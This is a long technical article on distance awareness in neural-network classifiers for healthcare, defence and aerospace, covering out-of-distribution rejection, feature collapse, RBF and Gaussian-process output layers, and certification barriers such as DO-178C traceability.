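# Distance awareness in neural networks for healthcare, defence and aerospace: interpretability, rejection and certification

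## What keeps neural networks out of safety-critical work?

A neural-network classifier learns from examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. If one is trained only on sensor data from drones and birds, it will label a balloon as "drone" or "bird", possibly with very high confidence. *Interpretable Learning with Distance Aware Radial Basis Function Networks* (Cramer and Allen, 2024) uses this example to illustrate distance awareness, which ordinary neural networks lack. A distance-aware network's stated uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data, so it could mark the balloon as unlike anything it was trained on and leave the decision to a person.

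Mistakes of this kind matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, radiation therapy machines and missile guidance. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, examines what happens when engineers build machine learning, the wider family of techniques that includes neural networks, into such systems. It describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

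### How training works

Training uses pairs of an input, x, and its correct label, y. The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights, then applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer receives a list of numbers, h(x), which are the coordinates of a point in the feature space. A well-trained drone-and-bird classifier places drones on one side of this space and birds on the other, so a flat boundary can separate them.

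The last layer computes a score z for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / [sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k]

If the drone score is 4 and the bird score is 0, the drone probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 0.98. The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A loss function measures how wrong the probabilities are, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class. An algorithm such as gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training examples.

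A network trained only to tell drones from birds has no output for "neither", so it must classify a balloon as one or the other. Its two softmax probabilities sum to one, so its confidence, the larger of the two, never falls below 0.5, whatever the sensor picks up. The training loss falls as the network gets better at separating drones from birds, but it contains no term for how far a new input lies from the training examples. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those the training data represent. The balloon is OOD for this network, and the National Academies give the medical example of an X-ray that shows a disease absent from the training set.

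Deciding what counts as "unlike" is hard. The National Academies point out that images have so many pixels that every image is quite far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel. Distance in feature space can be more informative, but only if the network keeps different inputs apart. Sometimes it maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same point, which researchers call feature collapse. If the network places a balloon among drones in feature space, no later calculation can tell it from a drone.

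### Uncertainty, rejection and assurance

The balloon is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Training the network on pictures of balloons would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. Cramer and Allen give the example of a handwritten 3 that resembles an 8. More handwriting samples would not settle which digit the writer meant. They call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", which is a little strong. The National Academies advise engineers to track down its sources, since a better sensor or more careful labelling may remove some, but not all, of it.

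Softmax probabilities can express the ambiguity of the 3 by splitting between two classes. According to Cramer and Allen, softmax probabilities capture only this kind of uncertainty. This too looks overstated, since the softmax network in their experiment still rejected 80 per cent of the unfamiliar images. Confidence figures must also be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct. If a system gives a probability of 0.99 that a pedestrian is heading for one of a set of places, that should be true 99 times in 100.

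A network with usable uncertainty estimates can reject an input, returning no class and passing the input to a person or a fallback system. Coverage is the share of inputs the network classifies, so a network that rejects 100 images in 1,000 has a coverage of 90 per cent. Novelty rejection applies when an input is unlike all known classes, and ambiguity rejection when it resembles more than one. Cramer and Allen's network does both with radial basis function (RBF) output units. Each unit stores the centroid, or central point, of one class, and its response falls as the input gets further from that point. The network rejects an input as novel if it is far from every centroid and as ambiguous if it is close to several.

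Engineers can specify in advance the conditions under which a system should work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For a driver-assistance system, this might be freeways in daytime and good weather. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from one camera, for sideways offsets of up to 10 metres and rotations of up to 15 degrees. The network has to reject images from outside those limits. A runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs or outputs during operation, can trigger a fallback when a system leaves its ODD. Odd lighting and stray objects on the tarmac have no such clear limits, so to detect them a monitor needs some measure of how unfamiliar an image is.

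Whether this helps a product enter service depends on who accepts it as evidence. Assurance is the justified argument that a system is safe enough. Engineers often write it up as a safety case, in which evidence and reasoning support each claim. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of the system. Some sectors and jurisdictions require it, while others require only evidence of compliance.

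### One missing property

Cramer and Allen name three barriers to the adoption of neural networks in healthcare, defence and aerospace: the networks are hard to interpret, they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and they fail to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They write that all three "in a sense" result from a lack of distance awareness.

If a network's uncertainty rises with distance from its training data, it will have low confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs almost by definition. The hard part is building a network that behaves this way.

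Distance awareness could also help against adversarial attacks, though the link is less direct. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that causes a large mistake. The National Academies give the example of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich after a change invisible to the eye. Cramer and Allen rely on a 2014 remark by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that RBF networks have low confidence when an attack fools them. The reasoning is that an ordinary network is confident almost everywhere, so an image pushed over the decision boundary gets a confident wrong label. A network that is confident only near its training data should have low confidence in the changed image, unless the attacker finds a change that puts the image near the wrong centroid. Neither of the two experiments in Cramer and Allen's paper includes an attack.

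Of these obstacles, distance awareness addresses interpretability least well. Cramer and Allen call their network more interpretable because it places similar inputs close together in feature space and gives better uncertainty estimates. The National Academies are concerned with a different problem, that nobody can inspect the internals of a large network and work out how it defines its features or where its training left gaps. A distance-aware network has just as many weights, and they are no easier to interpret.

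Ethan Cramer is a research engineer and Randal Allen the chief scientist at Lone Star Analysis. Their eleven-page paper, number 24257, appeared at the 2024 Interservice/Industry Training, Simulation and Education Conference (I/ITSEC) in Orlando. Experts review candidate papers for the conference, according to the University at Buffalo (2022). Most of the method comes from earlier machine-learning research, including the formal definition of distance awareness and the RBF output layer. The reference list contains no aviation, medical or military standard. The paper is an engineering proposal motivated by its claim about three barriers, which the experiments do not test as a whole.

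### Barriers outside the thesis

The National Academies' longer list of difficulties includes all three of Cramer and Allen's barriers, as well as errors on familiar inputs. The best image classifier that the National Academies cite misclassifies 3 per cent of ImageNet, a standard test set, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The first rate is 30 million times the second, although the comparison is rough because one covers images and the other system failures. The committee thinks that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. Its suggestions include extra sensors, such as radar, and components that quantify their uncertainty on each input, so that the system relies only on the more certain answers. Distance awareness would be useful in such components. But to close the gap by itself, rejection would have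 to catch all but about one in 30 million errors, many of which occur on ordinary inputs close to the training data.

Requirements are another barrier. In conventional engineering, testers check each component against a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that a learned component's specification is instead a set of training examples, because nobody knows how to write "there is a car in this image" as a condition on pixels. That set can never be complete, because there are too many possible images. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2020 paper from Mälardalen University and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues consider an image of 512 by 512 pixels with 2²⁴ possible colours for each pixel. There are 2 to the power of about 6.3 million different images of this kind.

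Their main example, an aircraft that lands by camera, illustrates what the requirements must specify. When the aircraft is far from the runway, the danger is a false detection, such as mistaking a highway for a runway. Near the ground, the danger is missing an obstacle, and it hardly matters whether the system identifies the obstacle correctly. A distance-aware network could flag the obstacle as unfamiliar, but it could not determine which errors matter at each stage of the approach or what weather and terrain the training images should cover.

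Poor coverage in the training data can also keep a network from detecting new classes. According to the National Academies, networks learn only the features that their training task requires, so they may miss a new class that differs from the known ones in some way that never varied during training. For example, if shape alone separates drones from birds, a network may discard texture and would then mistake a drone-shaped balloon for a drone. Engineers have to assume that their data vary in all the ways that matter, and the committee notes that they cannot check this before deployment.

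Neural networks also undermine traceability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, developers should trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to its requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a trained network breaks this chain because its behaviour comes from the training process and the weights, neither of which the requirements document specifies. The paper also partly attributes the problem to non-deterministic output. Forsberg and colleagues give a better account for a classifier like the one in the balloon case. Once such a network stops learning, it returns the same output for the same input, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can make only statistical claims about the rest.

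The National Academies use "traceability" in a slightly different sense, to mean the ability to trace an error to the relevant training data or to a violation of the operating domain. Novelty rejection provides part of this by identifying inputs that lack similar training examples. It does not help trace a confident wrong answer on an input close to the training data. An investigator would want to know which examples led to that answer, and the committee lists scalable methods for finding them as a research gap.

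Neural networks can also lose accuracy after deployment, when their input data change. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems that diagnose pneumonia do poorly on data from other hospitals. A distance-aware network might give early warning of such a shift. The remedy is to collect new data and retrain, and the National Academies committee considers repeating this cycle a requirement wherever new kinds of object or disease keep appearing. But retraining changes the weights, and evidence about the old network does not automatically apply to the new one. Forsberg and colleagues freeze the network before use, which avoids this problem but also stops the network from learning anything new. They do this partly because they regard networks that learn in operation as more open to attack.

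Forsberg and colleagues sketch a landing system in which a separate detector estimates the uncertainty of the main network, a role they call "extremely important". They also include a monitor for transient hardware faults, a check on the history of past outputs, a safety monitor that uses no neural network, a redundant system and three types of sensor. They had built only a small part of this design and concluded that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would be worth the effort.

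### Certification and use

Neural networks are already in use in all three sectors. The National Academies list medical imaging, avionics, and unmanned aerial and underwater vehicles among the applications of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. Neural networks are easier to use where a person stays in charge. Designers of surgical robots, for instance, typically address safety by encouraging or requiring expert supervision. AI already supports operations in commercial aviation but faces certification challenges in safety-critical roles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

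Some barriers to certification have little to do with how neural networks work. The National Academies note that many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain applications of it. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, describe both technical and procedural barriers, as well as remaining differences between US and European policies. A joint industry committee has been working on the missing aviation guidance since 2019. SAE International (2025), one of the committee's two parent bodies, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026.

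Healthcare and defence differ from aviation. Valentin writes that the first approval of a medical device that uses machine learning to make screening decisions autonomously came in 2018, and that the device did not use deep learning. The National Academies remark that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use, so a network whose errors would rule it out of an airliner might still be acceptable to an air force.

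## Why is an ordinary network confident about unfamiliar inputs?

An ordinary network can label a balloon "drone" with high confidence for two reasons, and fixing one may leave the other in place. The last layer computes confidence from an input's distance to the boundary between drones and birds, and a balloon may lie far from that boundary on the drone side. The earlier layers may also give the balloon nearly the same features as a drone, a fault called feature collapse.

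### Confidence and the decision boundary

With two classes, the softmax formula depends only on the difference Δ between the drone score and the bird score:

p(drone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

An ordinary last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the features, so the difference Δ is zero on a flat decision boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The training examples influence where the boundary goes, but the formula does not include their distance from a new input. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason why ordinary classifiers are not distance-aware.

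Suppose there is a single feature x, the training birds are at −1, the training drones are at +1, and training has produced Δ = 2x. At x = 1, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. At x = 10, far from every training example, Δ is 20 and the confidence is within about two parts in a billion of 1. The network is therefore more confident about this unfamiliar input than about a typical drone. An RBF unit centred at 1 with unit width instead has the response exp(−(x − 1)²/2), which falls from 1 at the centre to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ at x = 10. A bird unit centred at −1 would respond even more weakly, so an RBF network would reject the input as novel.

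*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this behaviour also occurs when inputs have more than one dimension. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the scores have the form Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.

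The theorem applies to networks in which no region's matrix V has two identical rows. For almost any input x to such a network, the softmax confidence in some class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α.

The proof starts by multiplying x by larger and larger numbers, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps growing. Softmax converts that gap into a probability approaching 1.

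The conditions are mild. If two rows were identical, two classes' scores would respond to the input in the same way throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth. The result covers most standard layer types, including convolutional and residual layers.

Cramer and Allen cite this theorem but wrongly explain "affine" as meaning "not distance preserving". A rotation followed by a shift is affine and preserves every distance. The network is overconfident because its scores keep growing along a straight line.

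Adjusting the softmax output afterwards does not help. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides every score by a constant. In the example, a constant of 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 0.88, but at x = 100 it is still close to 1. The same constant lowers confidence in a typical drone to 0.55. Hein and colleagues point out that a rejection rule based on the same output fails for the same reason.

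### How much the theorem proves about real images

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are confined to a fixed range. A photograph of a balloon therefore contains numbers in the same range as a photograph of a drone. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, so it cannot prove that a network will be highly confident about a balloon.

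They therefore tested the idea on four networks, each trained on a different standard image set. They scaled up images of random noise until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95 per cent. A network can thus be overconfident even on images with valid pixel values, although a camera is unlikely to produce noise of this kind.

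The results on ordinary pictures are less extreme. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of the same kinds and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. A network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, averaged 0.99 on digits and 0.65 on clothing. Confidence therefore fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far above 0.1, the value when a network gives ten classes equal probability.

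*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the gap between the highest score and the rest is generally wider for familiar inputs. This would explain how the softmax network in Cramer and Allen's experiment rejected most of the unfamiliar images. However, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that striped textures, which were unfamiliar to their ImageNet networks, produced about the same uncertainty as familiar images. They also found that familiar photographs showing several objects produced high uncertainty, because more than one label was correct. Softmax confidence measures doubt about which known label to choose, and an input can be unfamiliar without raising that doubt.

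RBF networks come with a guarantee in the other direction. Hein and colleagues consider one that places its units directly on the training inputs and applies softmax to their weighted sums. Let r be the distance from a new input to the nearest training input. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, provided that

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)]

Here γ sets how quickly a unit's response falls with distance, and A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. For units of width 1 at −1 and +1, each counting only towards its own class, γ is 1/2 and A is 2. With ε at 0.01, the condition becomes r ≥ 3.04, so the probability of "drone" must lie between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input at least that far from the nearest training example.

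Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks "a very important open problem". Putting RBF units on top of a neural network, as Cramer and Allen do, does not solve it, because the units respond to distance in feature space. The guarantee is only useful if an unfamiliar input is also far from the training examples in that space.

### Feature collapse

An ordinary network can be confident about an unfamiliar input because it can map that input to the same features as its training data. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of training points on a plane, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An ordinary network flattened the plane onto a line in feature space, which moved one of the unrelated points from an empty area onto the training data.

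No last layer g can undo this, because if the features h(balloon) and h(drone) are equal, so are g(h(balloon)) and g(h(drone)). *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the consequence for distance-based methods: the balloon is exactly as far from every centroid as the drone is. In the one-dimensional example, a balloon mapped to x = 1 would get the RBF unit's maximum response.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tested the two faults separately on two interlocking crescents of points. They gave one network a Gaussian process as its last layer, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises away from the training points. The network remained confident in areas without data because its earlier layers had mapped inputs from those areas close to the training points. A second network, with an ordinary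 last layer but earlier layers constrained to keep different inputs apart, was also overconfident. Only a network with both changes had low confidence away from the crescents.

The same thing can happen with photographs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues combined a Gaussian process with unconstrained layers and trained the network on CIFAR-10. They used a score called AUROC to measure how well its uncertainty separated unfamiliar pictures of house numbers from familiar pictures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network scored 0.498, even though it classified 93.6 per cent of familiar pictures correctly.

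A different Gaussian process method without constraints scored 0.876, so collapse is a matter of degree. Both methods reached about 0.96 with constrained layers, but the constrained networks also had a different architecture, which may account for some of the improvement.

Cramer and Allen concede that an RBF layer "does nothing to preserve the distance" between the input and the features, but they illustrate this with a fairly harmless case. Their network computes a separate feature space for each class. Without a constraint, unfamiliar points land among the points of the other class in each space. They are still far from both centroids, so the network should reject them. The picture of their softmax network shows a more dangerous case, where the unfamiliar points fall in a region of high confidence.

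### Why training discards the difference

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the National Academies' warning that networks learn only the features their training task requires. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs often share the features that distinguish a cat from a truck, and they overlapped heavily with the cats in feature space. A standard distance measure had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

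Larger networks learn more features, but Li and colleagues found that this improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs only slowly. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would never have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score on a hard set of unfamiliar classes. They call this gap irreducible. That is too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate some images that a linear one cannot, but the result does suggest that the features of familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap considerably in large networks.

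The problem may be especially bad for medical images. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. The features that identify an image as an X-ray cannot help to distinguish one disease from another, because every training image has them. The paper proves that an ideal learner would discard all information about whether an image is an X-ray, so it could confidently diagnose a picture of something else.

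The proof assumes that the domain features are statistically independent of the features that identify the class, and that training keeps only the information needed to predict the label. Ordinary training has no explicit penalty for keeping more, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may collapse only partly. Their measurements suggest that even partial collapse can make a network accept many unfamiliar images. When the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, networks trained on medical images also accepted 53 per cent of handwritten digits.

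In a further test, networks pretrained on varied images and then retrained on narrow sets accepted 38.9 per cent of images from other domains. Without the retraining, the pretrained features accepted only 0.9 per cent. This supports the claim that narrow training throws the information away, though the pretrained features were poor at spotting new classes within the same domain.

### The best prediction when nothing is known

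Liu and colleagues treat prediction on inputs unlike the training data as a game against nature. They first choose scoring rules on which a network does best only by giving the true probabilities, such as the negative logarithm from the previous section. Calibration alone is not enough, because a network that ignored its input and always gave drones a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated if half the objects were drones.

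Training data reveal the true probabilities for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, so it is impossible to minimise the average loss over all inputs. Liu and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case loss, assuming that the true label of an unfamiliar input is the one that makes the loss largest. The best prediction for an unfamiliar input is then uniform, with a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes.

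In the drone example, a network that gives "drone" a probability of 0.98 has a loss of about 4 if the truth is "bird", while one that gives each class 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 in either case. Moving away from 0.5 in either direction lowers the probability of one class and raises the loss if that class is the true one, so 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case loss.

The full solution blends the two cases:

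p(y given x) = [network's prediction] × P(x is familiar) + [1/K] × P(x is unfamiliar)

If an image has a 70 per cent chance of being familiar and the network would otherwise assign "drone" a probability of 0.98, the blended probability is 0.84. To compute this, the network must estimate how likely the input is to be familiar. Liu and colleagues conclude that this requires a good estimate of the input's distance from the training data, and they call distance awareness a necessary condition for the best uncertainty estimates.

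The last step is weaker than the rest, because the mathematics requires a probability that the input is familiar, and distance is only one way to estimate it. A separate detector trained on examples of unfamiliar objects might estimate it without measuring distance. That detector would have its own problems, but the proof does not rule it out.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues note that the uniform prediction is also conservative. Predicting uniformly means assuming that the truth is always as far as possible from the network's answer and that the classes have nothing in common, which is rarely the case in practice. They give the example of a pickup truck shown to a network trained only on ordinary trucks. "Truck" would be a sensible answer, but a uniform prediction would discard it.

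This kind of caution can make a network less accurate. Li and colleagues trained one network in the usual way and another to give uniform predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. On altered versions of familiar objects, the second network's accuracy was more than 10 per cent lower. The added caution would not justify that loss in a hospital with a new scanner, where the diseases are the same and only the images look different. The worst-case assumption is easier to defend where a wrong answer could cause a crash and a person or a fallback system can take over.

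The scoring rules also assume that one of the known labels is correct, but a balloon is neither a drone nor a bird. A network should give the same uniform prediction for a blurred object that is equally likely to be either. Someone who sees only the two probabilities therefore cannot tell whether the object is unfamiliar or ambiguous. The estimate of familiarity has to be available separately for the network to give the right reason for a rejection.

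### The formal definition

Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if some measure u(x) of its uncertainty, such as the variance of its predictions, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a monotonic function, one that never changes direction. The two versions of their paper define d differently. In 2020 it is the mean squared distance from x to the training examples. In 2022 it is the mean distance, without the square. Cramer and Allen, writing in 2024, use the 2020 version.

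Neither definition works well for data in clusters. With one training point at −1 and another at +1, the midpoint, 0, lies in an empty gap. Its squared distance to each point is 1, so the mean is 1. For the training point at +1, the squared distances are 0 and 4, so the mean is 2. The 2020 definition therefore places the midpoint closer to the training data than either training point. Without the square, all three are tied, as the table shows. The table also gives the distance to the nearest training point and the variance of a Gaussian process fitted to the two points without noise, using the same unit width as before.

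| Input | Mean squared distance (2020) | Mean distance (2022) | Nearest distance | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, a training point | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, the empty midpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| x = 10, far outside | 101 | 10 | 9 | 1.00 |

The fault in the 2020 version is general. With straight-line distance, the mean squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their average position plus a constant, so it measures how far an input is from the middle of the whole data set, even if the middle is empty. The 2022 version can fail in the same way with more clusters. For three training points at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, the mean distance is 1.15 at the empty centre but 1.33 at each corner.

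The Gaussian process fails the definition of distance awareness in this case, although both versions of the paper present it as the classic example of a distance-aware model. Its variance is 0 at the training points, rises to 0.35 in the gap and approaches 1 far away, as a distance-aware model's should. But the squared distances are 2 at the training points, 1 in the gap and 101 far away, and no monotonic function can map these to variances of 0, 0.35 and 1. The definition in the 2022 version also fails, because it assigns the same distance to two inputs with different variances.

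Cramer and Allen's RBF units also do better than the definition they quote. At the midpoint, units centred at −1 and +1 both respond with 0.61. Cramer and Allen usually set the threshold for accepting an input at 0.7, so the network would reject the midpoint. Distance to the nearest training example, which Hein and colleagues use in their RBF guarantee, is closer to what people seem to mean by distance awareness. It also ranks the three inputs in the table correctly.

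All of these definitions depend on how we measure the distance between two inputs. Liu and colleagues ask for a "suitable" metric that reflects meaningful differences, and for sentences they suggest comparing meanings instead of counting changed words. For images, a pixel-by-pixel metric could place a drone photographed against an unusual sky further from the training data than a balloon against a familiar one. A network could then satisfy the definition under that metric but reject the drone and accept the balloon.

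## How is a network made distance-aware?

A distance-aware network needs a last layer that responds to distance and earlier layers that resist feature collapse. Some methods build both into training. Others train a classifier first and measure distances between its features afterwards.

A more common way to estimate uncertainty is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of networks. Liu and colleagues also point out that if all the networks are confident far from the training data, so is their average. Distance-aware methods try to get a usable uncertainty estimate from a single pass through one network.

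### An output layer built from centroids

Researchers tried RBF output layers in image networks in the 1990s but soon abandoned them for softmax, because they were hard to train. A version that overcame the main difficulties, at least on small images, comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. They call the method deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It gives each class c a centroid e_c and a weight matrix W_c, and computes the response

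r_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

The double bars stand for straight-line length, n is the number of coordinates in a centroid, and the length scale σ sets how quickly the response falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the largest response and uses the distance to that class's centroid as its measure of uncertainty.

For their image networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose a length scale of 0.1. If every coordinate is 0.1 away from the centroid, the response is 0.61. It falls to 0.14 at 0.2 and to 0.01 at 0.3. Unlike softmax probabilities, the responses do not have to sum to one, so a balloon can get 0.01 for both "drone" and "bird".

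Training minimises a one-vs-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −[sum over classes c of y_c ln r_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − r_c)]

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A drone in the training data with responses of 0.9 for "drone" and 0.2 for "bird" has a loss of 0.33. If both responses were 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training therefore moves drones towards the drone centroid and away from the bird centroid. According to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), this loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, the type that Liu and colleagues use in their game against nature. The loss doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data, so it rewards true probabilities only on inputs similar to that data.

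The logarithm solves one of the old training problems. Far from a centroid, the response is almost flat, so a loss based directly on the response would have almost no gradient there. But ln r_c equals −‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖²/(2nσ²), which changes faster the further an example is from its centroid, so a badly placed example gets a strong correction.

The other problem was that the centroids were unstable. DUQ does not train them by gradient descent. Instead, it makes each centroid a running average of its class. After each batch of training examples, it updates a count N_c and a total m_c:

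N_c ← ρN_c + (1 − ρ) × [number of class-c examples in the batch]

m_c ← ρm_c + (1 − ρ) × [sum of W_c h(x) over those examples]

e_c = m_c / N_c

The constant ρ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. A batch loses half its influence after 69 further batches at 0.99 and after 693 at 0.999, so no single batch can move a centroid far. Without a penalty on large weights, the centroids would still drift further apart with every batch, because separating them lowers the loss.

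With these changes, the RBF network classified pictures of clothing as accurately as a softmax network. The separate weight matrices also let the network ignore a feature for one class and use it for another. If texture helps to recognise birds but not drones, the drone matrix can discard it while it stays in h(x) for the bird matrix to use.

### A Gaussian process as the output layer

An RBF layer compares an input with one centroid per class. A Gaussian process compares it with all the training examples. Liu and colleagues use one as the last layer in their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It measures the similarity of two inputs with a function called a kernel:

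k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2)

Before it has any data, the process treats the score at every input as a random quantity with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It assumes that similar inputs have strongly correlated scores, so a training example reduces the uncertainty about nearby inputs but barely changes it for distant ones.

The exact calculation needs a table of similarities between every pair of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this table has 2.5 billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. Classification also leads to equations with no exact solution. SNGP handles these two problems with two standard approximations.

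To avoid the large table, SNGP converts h(x) into a list φ(x) of D random features:

φ_j(x) = √(2/D) cos(w_j · h(x) + b_j)

The numbers in w_j come from a standard normal distribution, b_j is a random number between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The product φ(x) · φ(x′) then approximates the kernel. Averaging the product of the two cosines over b_j gives half the cosine of w_j · (h(x) − h(x′)), and averaging that cosine over w_j gives exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2). The half and the sum over D terms together give a factor of D/2, which the factor 2/D cancels.

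Liu and colleagues use 1,024 random features, which give a typical error of 0.02 to 0.03 in a similarity. With this many features, SNGP needs a table of only 1,024 by 1,024 entries, about a million. On a simple one-dimensional problem, the approximation behaved like an exact Gaussian process apart from some ripples caused by the cosines.

A class score is now the weighted sum φ(x) · β, and gradient descent can learn the weights β together with the rest of the network. This gives a single best value for β. The second approximation, named after Laplace, estimates how far β could move from that value without fitting the training data much worse. It assumes that the plausible values form a bell-shaped distribution around the best one, and it takes their spread from the curvature of the loss. For two classes, the spread is a matrix S, given by

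S⁻¹ = τI + [sum over training examples i of p_i(1 − p_i) φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ]

I is the identity matrix, τ sets the uncertainty when there is no data, and p_i is the probability the network assigns to one of the classes for training example i. SNGP can compute the sum in a single pass through the data at the end of training.

The variance for a new input is

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

If the input is far from every training example, φ(x) is nearly at right angles to every φ(x_i). The training data then barely reduce the variance, which stays close to its maximum of 1/τ. Training examples similar to the input reduce it more.

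The variance also depends on the network's predicted probabilities, through the factor p_i(1 − p_i), so it is not a pure measure of distance. Suppose τ is 1 and 100 training examples have the same features as the new input. If the network gives those examples a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.04. If it gives them 0.99, the variance is 0.50, although the distance is zero in both cases.

SNGP then lowers its confidence by dividing the scores by √(1 + π var(x)/8) before it applies softmax. This correction is small: with a score difference of 4 and a variance of 1, it lowers the probability of "drone" from 0.98 to 0.97. Confidence falls mostly because the scores themselves tend to zero far from the data, since φ(x) has little in common with any training example there. Scores of zero give each class the same probability, which matches the uniform prediction that Liu and colleagues derived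 for unfamiliar inputs.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Neither output layer can undo feature collapse, so Liu and colleagues want the earlier layers to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the inputs and L₁ is greater than zero. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, since a balloon and a drone at distance 1 must have features at least L₁ apart. The upper limit stops small changes, such as sensor noise, from moving the features far. The upper limit alone is not enough, because a network that mapped every input to the same point would satisfy it.

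### The gradient penalty

DUQ encourages this behaviour by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ × (‖∇ₓ [sum of r_c(x) over classes]‖² − 1)²

The gradient, ∇ₓ, lists how fast the summed response changes as each input value changes. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1. It grows when the response is too sensitive or not sensitive enough to the input, so researchers call it two-sided. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

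Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared versions of the penalty on the two interlocking crescents of points. The network was confident only near the crescents when trained with the two-sided penalty, but it was confident far from them when trained without a penalty. A one-sided penalty, which applies only when the network is too sensitive, did not help.

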